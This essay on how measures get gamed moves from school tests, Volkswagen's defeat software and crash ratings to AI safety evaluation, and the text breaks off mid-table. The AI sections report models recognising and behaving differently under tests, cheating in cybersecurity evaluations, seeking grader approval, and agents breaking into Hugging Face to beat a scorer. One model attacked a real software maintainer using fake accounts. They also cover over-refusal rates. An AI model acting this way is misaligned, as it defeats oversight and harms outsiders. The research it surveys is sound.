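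Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores (for pupils aged nine or ten) rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, a very large gain for two years, but did not rise at all on the federal test. Between 1992 and 1996, mathematics scores on the state test rose by 0.61 standard deviations in the fourth grade and 0.52 in the eighth, while scores on the federal test rose by 0.17 and 0.13. About a quarter of the mathematics gain therefore carried over to the federal test, which teachers had no reason to prepare for.

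Teachers had most likely concentrated on the format of the state test and the topics it covered most often. The two tests were not identical, so some of the missing gain could be knowledge that only the state test covered. But Kentucky had designed its test to assess much the same skills as the federal one, so this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Pupils may also try less hard when a result does not matter, but that would lower the federal scores in every year. It would hide a gain only if pupils' effort had fallen over the period.

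### The cars that knew they were in a laboratory

A car maker needs legal approval to sell a model, and the emissions part of that approval depends on a laboratory test. A technician drives the car on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments collect the exhaust. The schedule is public because results would not otherwise be comparable.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this procedure. It monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows the official schedule almost exactly. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases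 that damage the lungs. Full control would have used more fuel or more of the fluid that cleans the exhaust, and in some models would have worn out the soot filter sooner, so customers would have noticed the cost.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by accident. In a study published in 2014, they put portable instruments in the back of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet the standard on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next models, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

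The laboratory had measured the exhaust correctly. More precise instruments or a hundred repeated tests would have produced the same low figure, because the cars were clean in the laboratory. In Kentucky at least part of the gain in mathematics had carried over, but passing the laboratory test was almost no evidence of how clean a car was on the road.

### Crash ratings and the passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by car insurers, crash-tests new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It cannot keep a car off the market, but buyers read the ratings and carmakers advertise them.

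Better ratings went with fewer deaths. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, two of the institute's researchers, studied real crashes in which another vehicle or an object struck the driver's side. They reported in 2011 that drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. Drivers of acceptable cars were 64% less likely to die, and drivers of marginal cars 49%. The study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the type and weight of the car. It included only cars with side airbags, so the airbags alone could not explain the result. It also compared only people who had already crashed, which removes much of the advantage well-rated cars may get from attracting careful drivers. The steady improvement from poor to good is what we would expect if the test measured real protection.

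In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many models did badly, but makers redesigned them, and within a few years most of the redesigned models earned a good rating. Nobody tested the passenger's side until 2016, when the institute's engineers ran the same kind of crash on that side with seven small sport utility vehicles that had good driver's-side ratings. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, did well enough to earn a good rating. In a Toyota RAV4 the structure pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open.

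Some makers had evidently strengthened only the side that the institute tested. This is a milder failure than the one at the eye clinic, where the hospital took appointments away from existing patients to give them to new ones. The RAV4's passengers had probably not lost any protection, but they had missed an improvement that the driver received.

### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

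In these cases, how strongly a target was enforced does not explain whether it led to improvement or distortion. Hospital managers could lose their jobs over the four-hour target, which seems to have saved lives, but the same star ratings led ambulance services to falsify their response times. The crash institute had no formal power over anyone, yet its tests led manufacturers to strengthen their cars, in some cases on only one side.

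The easiest way to get a better number mattered more. A hospital could shorten a wait by treating the patient sooner. It could also cheat by admitting a patient unnecessarily, but that patient left the queue too. For an ambulance service, rewriting the time was easier than stationing more vehicles. The difference lay in who kept the record rather than in how well the measure matched the goal on paper, since a quick ambulance response is surely as valuable as a short hospital wait. The crash institute buys its cars from dealers and does its own measuring, so carmakers can't rewrite their results.

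An independent tester was not enough in Volkswagen's case because the car could behave differently during the test than outside it. Makers also knew every detail of the crash test and designed for it, but drivers still benefited because a car's body stays the same after the test, and the steel that protects a dummy also protects a person on the road. Publishing a test does little harm if passing it requires a lasting change in the thing tested, but much more if people can prepare only for the test, as Kentucky's teachers could.

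Even when a measure was sound, whatever it left out could get worse. How much worse depended on whether the unmeasured work drew on the same resources as the measured work. Eye patients with follow-up appointments competed with new patients for the same doctors, while a car's passenger door competes with the driver's door only for money and weight. Researchers found these harms only because somebody happened to check something other than the target, by reading a hospital's incident forms or running a second crash test. All the cases in which a target turned out well come from fields that already kept a separate record, usually of deaths.

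## How developers adapt to safety tests

Kentucky's teachers prepared pupils for one particular test, and an AI developer can prepare a model in much the same way by training it on similar questions. A developer can also raise a safety score by making the model refuse more often, reporting only the tests on which it does well, or presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. There is direct evidence for some of these practices, occasionally from developers themselves. Others are suspected because of odd patterns in the scores.

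### Coaching for the Chinese test

The Cyberspace Administration of China was testing chatbots before the current national standard took effect, and companies learned to pass by trial and error. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report of July 2024 in which an employee of a Hangzhou company described a visit from the regulator's team. The company failed without learning clearly why, asked other companies for advice, and passed on its second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", a process that took months. Drawing on the same report, *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) says that companies usually prepared by removing problematic material from the training data and then adding a database of sensitive words.

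In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise reports a similar account from Chinese lawyers who guided companies through registration in 2024. A company gives officials test accounts and may have to fine-tune its model several times before the officials are satisfied. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. By August 2024, companies had registered 190 models. The government publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

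Some firms now specialise in this preparation. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a new "cottage industry" of agencies that work like exam tutors, helping companies train chatbots to meet the requirements that took effect in November 2025. The Financial Times had already spoken to staff at groups that helped companies through the process in 2024.

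Coaching a chatbot to pass a test can still give the regulator what it wanted, provided the chatbot avoids forbidden subjects with everyone. The test has failed if the chatbot discusses them freely afterwards. The available evidence suggests that chatbots keep avoiding these subjects after the test. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes an American government memo that reported more signs of censorship in each new version of Chinese models. In China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model gave a satisfactory answer to only one of 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China, and evaded most of the others.

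Neither finding shows that the government's test caused the change. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports hearing in one conversation that the regulator was being fairly hands-off, and suggests that company culture may explain more of the difference between laboratories. The first claim is hearsay and the second is a hypothesis, but they fit the variety of methods companies have used. According to PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators*, some replaced sensitive answers in real time, while others banned every topic related to President Xi Jinping.

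### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains questions from a test. A developer may add them on purpose, but they can also get in by accident, because public benchmarks spread across the web, where developers collect billions of words of text. In either case, the model may pass the test by remembering the answers.

The clearest documented case comes from developers who checked their own work. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier, a model that sorts harmful text from harmless text. Before reporting results on six public benchmarks, its developers searched their training data for exact copies of the test items. They found that they had trained the classifier on one of the benchmarks, PL-Guard. On that benchmark its F1 score for detecting unsafe text was 0.997. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items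 that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The developers attributed their near-perfect score (a perfect classifier scores 1) to memorisation and excluded the score. Their search would have missed any reworded test item.

Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a drop in scores on new questions. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used attack detector, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen examples, so it caught none of the harmful ones. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the two tests may also involve different tasks, since a detector built to spot attempts to hijack a model may not recognise a plainly worded harmful request.

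*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens prompts. Its accuracy was 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 that the researchers had written. They suspected overfitting, perhaps through contamination of the training data. But the new prompts used context to hide their purpose, while the public ones were openly harmful. Another screening model, Nemotron-Safety-8B, fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Both models kept about 37% of their original accuracy, so harder prompts could account for much of the drop.

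The strongest recent evidence of leaked questions concerns benchmarks in general. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) examined base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced whole test questions and their reference answers, although the prompt contained neither. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A developer who starts from a public base model can therefore inherit leaked test questions without knowing it.

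Leaks probably matter less for some safety tests. A benchmark of harmful requests often has no answer to memorise, so a model that has seen the requests still has to learn to decline them. Leaks matter more for multiple-choice tests and labelled examples for classifiers, because these include the answers.

Accusations of deliberate cheating are easier to find than proof. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) mentions a claim on a Chinese forum that companies can easily cheat on C-Eval, a public benchmark of exam questions, and that they rely on private tests to judge their own models. C-Eval comes from researchers and, unlike the government's assessment, has no legal force.

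### Refusing more

Many safety tests for AI agents do not penalize a model that refuses every task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 24 of 40 agent safety benchmarks as measuring only safety, not usefulness.

Even a test that includes harmless cases can reward indiscriminate caution if its scoring rule is poor. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide which were unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what a model would score by answering "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, and its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. So

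F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

With π at 52.7%, this comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, would give the constant answer 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Wang and colleagues did not show that any developer had exploited this loophole.

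Developers can also block requests before the model sees them. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 only because their providers' filters blocked the prompts. The best score from a model's own behaviour was 0.89, for Claude Haiku 4.5. A filter protects users of that service, but a buyer cannot tell from the perfect score how the model would respond to a request that got past it.

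Whether refusals have become excessive depends on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the classic tests of over-refusal, the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts. Developers may have taught their models to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones, or they may have corrected only the kinds of mistakes these tests check for.

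Newer tests in specialised settings give less reassuring results. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate. The overall refusal rate was 30.2% counting only clear refusals, but 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond were included. A developer that can choose how to define a refusal therefore has considerable freedom over the rate it reports.

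*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested whether agents correctly chose to go ahead with an action or hold back, using 106 scenarios under 30 combinations of model and settings. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead (about 470 times) and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back (15 times). Some of this caution may be sensible, because a mistaken payment can cost more than a delayed one. The result also fits the earlier finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that models that are stricter on harmful requests tend to over-refuse. None of these studies can show whether developers made their models more cautious to improve a score.

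### Choosing which results to publish

Most published scores for leading models come from the companies that built them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which studied tests of coding and scientific reasoning, found that independent checks arrive weeks or months after a release. HELM Safety had already criticized self-reporting in safety testing, where each developer chose what to report.

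The choice of tests can make a great difference, because safety tests rank models differently. Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm on the same 18 models. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Each model in the table came first on one measure.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
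|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **0.97** | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | **0.85** | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | **0.94** | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | **0.89** |

Meta could truthfully advertise Llama-3.1-8B as the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, although the model recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability. The score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses.

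A developer can find a test on which even a mediocre model ranks well. If a model's rank on each of five unrelated tests were pure luck, its best rank would, on average, put it ahead of five-sixths of its rivals. Real tests are somewhat correlated, but the median correlation between the benchmarks in this study was only 0.22.

Small selections of models can mislead researchers too. Using seven models, Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the recognition of safe records, and took it for a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

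This shows how much a developer could gain by publishing selectively, but not how often developers do so. An outsider would need to see a company's unpublished tests to prove that it had hidden a bad result.

### Safetywashing

A developer can also raise some safety scores without doing any safety work, by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and measured how many benchmarks would allow it. Their method had three steps:

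1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total along which the models differ most, to give each model a capability score. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

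Capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly measures little beyond capability. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
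| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Reading the text correctly | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Declining harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with its accuracy. The first, the Brier score, adds the squared error in confidence to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has perfectly justified confidence, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of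 the time and always reports 85% confidence gets a better score, 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, even though its confidence is too low.

Ren and colleagues also named Google DeepMind, which had reported as a safety result its improvement on BBQ questions whose text gives the answer. The benchmark's creators had included those questions only for comparison, so this was a misuse of the score, whether or not the company intended it.

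A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, and Ren and colleagues accept that such problems will probably shrink as models improve. They object to crediting this improvement to safety research. They also warn that overall risk can rise at the same time, because the more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon. Yu and colleagues make a related point about chemistry, where the same ability helps people who want to teach the subject and people who want to poison someone.

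Later studies mostly extend these findings. Wang and colleagues found that F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while scores for recognizing safe records had a correlation of 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 on their first nine models, which again shows the risk of relying on small samples. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety, measured by their tendency to act dangerously, and their quality, measured by their popularity on a public leaderboard. *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that agents that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely when they use a computer.

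Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between developers. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct fell in five of the newer models and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

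Computer code is a partial exception. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded that newer models were smarter but not safer. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in all seven model families it examined, the newest models did better than the first on a measure that requires code to both work and be secure. But security did not always improve as fast as the ability to write working code.

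These results conflict less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues had already found that capability raises scores most on tests of what a model knows and much less on tests of what it tends to do, and most of the newer studies use the second kind of test. A developer who reports a better safety score should therefore say how closely scores on that test correlate with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

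### Telling improvement from preparation

Developers accused of training for the test can fairly reply that training on requests that drew dangerous answers is also how they make a model safer. A model that learned from a benchmark not to write fraudulent emails will also refuse to write them for criminals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by substantially more than general progress in capability would predict. A higher score is therefore not evidence of gaming, even if the developer trained on questions very similar to those in the test.

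The gain matters to the extent that it carries over to questions the developer has never seen. To measure this, a tester can write fresh prompts on the same subjects after training has finished, then give both the public test and the fresh one to the old and new versions of the model. Suppose the old version scores 80% on the public test and 76% on the fresh one, while the new version scores 95% and 88%. The old version's scores show that the fresh prompts are slightly harder. The new version gained 15 points on the public test and 12 on the fresh one, so about four-fifths of the improvement carried over. In Kentucky, about a quarter of the gain in mathematics carried over.

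Without the old version, a tester cannot separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, which was the problem with Qwen3Guard's 57-point gap. The fresh set also has to be large. Given the scores above, and treating all results as independent, a tester would need about 2,200 prompts in each set for the three-point shortfall to reach two standard errors. Asking both versions the same questions would usually reduce that number.

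The fresh prompts should include harmless requests, to show whether the model has simply become stricter.

| Fresh harmful requests declined | Fresh harmless requests answered | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up about as much as on the public test | No change | The model is safer |
| No change | No change | The model learned the public questions |
| Up | Down | The model has become stricter in general |

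*AIR-BENCH Live* replaced old prompts with modern ones. Scores fell on average, and they fell most among the models that complied most with harmful requests. If strict models had scored well because they had memorised the old prompts, their scores should have fallen most. The result is evidence against memorisation, but the strict models may still have scored well because they are strict in general.

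A real gain in capability also raises scores on fresh questions, so these can't show whether an improvement came from safety work or from a more capable model. To find out, a developer has to apply the safety training to one copy of a model and compare it with a copy that didn't get the training. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have often agreed on such controls and then dropped them.

The comparison also assumes that a model treats a fresh test as it treats an ordinary user, an assumption that failed for Volkswagen's cars.

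## How models themselves respond to being tested

A language model can come to recognise a safety test without anyone programming it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to recognise the laboratory. Test prompts often look unlike anything a customer would send. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters more in a safety test than in a school exam, because a safety tester wants to know how the model ordinarily behaves, while an examiner wants to see pupils' best work.

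Discussions of the problem often run together four kinds of behaviour, which the table illustrates with an invented chatbot.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing a test | The chatbot remarks in its reasoning that a request for a poison recipe looks like a test, then refuses, as it would have done anyway |
| Behaving differently because of the test | It refuses when it suspects a test, but answers the same request from a customer |
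| Breaking a test's rules to score | Told to solve a puzzle unaided, it looks up the solution |
| Seeking the grader's approval in general | It gives whatever answer it expects a grader to reward, even if the user wants something else |

A chatbot can do any one of these without the others. For example, it might look up the solution without suspecting a test, just as it might take a forbidden shortcut in ordinary work. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 60% for evaluation awareness, and takes this to mean that the model both recognised the test and adjusted its responses. To show the adjustment, a tester would also need to know how the model responds when it doesn't suspect a test.

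### Noticing a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that text mentions a test. They can also search a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, for a pattern that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of awareness both inside six openly available models and in their written outputs. They found an internal pattern by comparing prompts that announced a real user with prompts that announced an AI evaluator. Given one benchmark question and one real conversation, the pattern at each model's best layer told them apart more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the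 internal and written measures never exceeded 0.19. The absence of such signs in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model has not detected a test. The internal measure, however, may respond partly to the style of benchmark questions, whether or not the model connects that style with being tested.

Models now write more often that they suspect they are being tested. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Some of the increase seems to be a by-product of training for other purposes. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two versions of an open model that were identical except that one had about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct answers. That version mentioned being tested about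 twice as often.

### Does recognising a test change the answer?

Models tend to refuse more often when their output mentions a test, but a blatantly dangerous request could cause both the mention and the refusal. To measure the effect of test awareness, researchers have to vary it while keeping the request the same.

Several teams have studied how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior by "steering", which means adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper, used steering in what it called the first quantitative study of this effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

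There is a difficulty with this evidence. The pattern that researchers subtract may overlap with whatever makes the model refuse, in which case steering would reduce refusals directly, even if awareness had no effect on them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the two effects, which makes theirs the most informative recent study. Their main experiment used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and had four steps:

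1. They found the sentences in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and ranked its neurons by how differently they behaved in those sentences and in the rest of the same reasoning.
2. They fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average value outside those sentences, and counted how often the model mentioned a test and how often it refused.
3. They did the same to equally many randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.
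4. They fixed the top-ranked neurons again, but preserved whatever those neurons contributed directly to refusal.

Fixing 5,000 top-ranked neurons almost eliminated written remarks about being tested. Across the models and benchmarks in the main experiments, rates that had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% fell to at most 1.4%, while fixing random neurons had little effect. QwQ-32B also refused less often, but the loss of these remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that drop. The fourth step showed that about half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. The rest could come from awareness that the model did not put into words, or from something else these neurons do. Attributing the whole drop to test awareness would therefore exaggerate how much awareness inflates safety scores. The breakdown covers refusals by one model, so it may not hold for agents that carry out long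 tasks.

Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), also found at most small effects on open models' answers when they inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning or removed them. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which this kind of edit did change how often models took covert actions. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an independent researcher's analysis of 32,000 runs of six models, found that the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than anything the models wrote about tests.

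However, averages can hide large effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and measured 140 effects of reframing HarmBench requests. Only 21 were statistically significant, and about seven would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. But in the most extreme case, compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points.

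Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior a lot even when remarking on the test changes it little, because a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add optional labels to computer code more often in test-like settings. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. One model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a second model added them 65 points more often. The habit can therefore persist when the reasoning doesn't mention tests, but because the researchers trained it into the models, the experiment doesn't show how often such habits arise on their own.

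*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the measurement with a sentence before each prompt stating that it was a test of the model's behaviour. The bias fell greatly for almost all the models. The paper concludes that the models had probably not recognised the test before, since the sentence would have told them nothing new if they had. That is reasonable, though the sentence might also have strengthened a faint suspicion that they were being tested.

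Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with potentially harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that they tested its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that they tested its limits. A model may also be less careful if it believes the situation is not real.

### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

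In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the tests it examined, a model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while obeying rules about what it could attack. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model broke those rules or left the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Another AI model reviewed every run for such attempts.

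All five models tried to cheat in some runs, although AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the other models had about as many runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably is not. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

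Cheating inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. Before it publishes capability results, AISI reads the transcripts by hand, which takes time. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results. It also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking the models was not a reliable substitute for checking, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40%.

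AISI does not treat cheating as proof that a model intended to deceive. The cheating rates also don't show that the models knew they were being tested or wanted a grader's approval. A model trained to finish tasks might take the same shortcuts for a customer.

### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader decides which outputs earn a reward. The developer hopes that the model will learn the task, but it may learn to seek the grader's approval instead, a tendency called reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that seeks approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal.

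*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an older experiment. A program earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, which nobody could have detected until the coin was somewhere else.

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, similarly separated the grader from the goal. They trained models further on invented documents in which the grader rewarded behavior that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then counted how often each model did what the grader rewarded and how often it did what users or developers wanted. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities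 and included no safety training. Later versions did what the grader rewarded more often.

This is better evidence of reward-seeking than any count of cheating attempts, because the researchers changed the grader's stated preferences and observed whether the model's behavior followed them. It shows that the tendency can grow during training. It does not show how common the tendency is in the models people use, which have usually had safety training as well. The motive could also be something close to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a classic reward-seeker as a model whose goal is a high reward in the current episode, and argues that several related motives are roughly as plausible or more so, and carry different risks.

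The same month, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in supposedly isolated environments. Over several days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in pursuit of a score. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's investigation, for which the three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 took part in the attack.

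METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had described the break-in as an attempt to get a benchmark solution. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats. They would have had little reason to do this if they were only trying to get the answers.

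That behaviour fits reward-seeking, but the agents' task ended with a scorer's verdict, and they may have pursued that verdict without caring about graders in any other setting. The evidence about their motive is also imperfect, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

Later in July, AISI found that models in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. At the time, AISI gave models internet access in these tests and had switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that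 the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They expanded the summary with up to 16 statements suggesting or confirming that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

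With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Even so, a model's answers to benchmark questions about whether an action is wrong can be a misleading guide to what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

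Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited the project's use of an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them too. It gave invalid reasons more often than any other model compared, and all of them supported the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, though they lacked the details of Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

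The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
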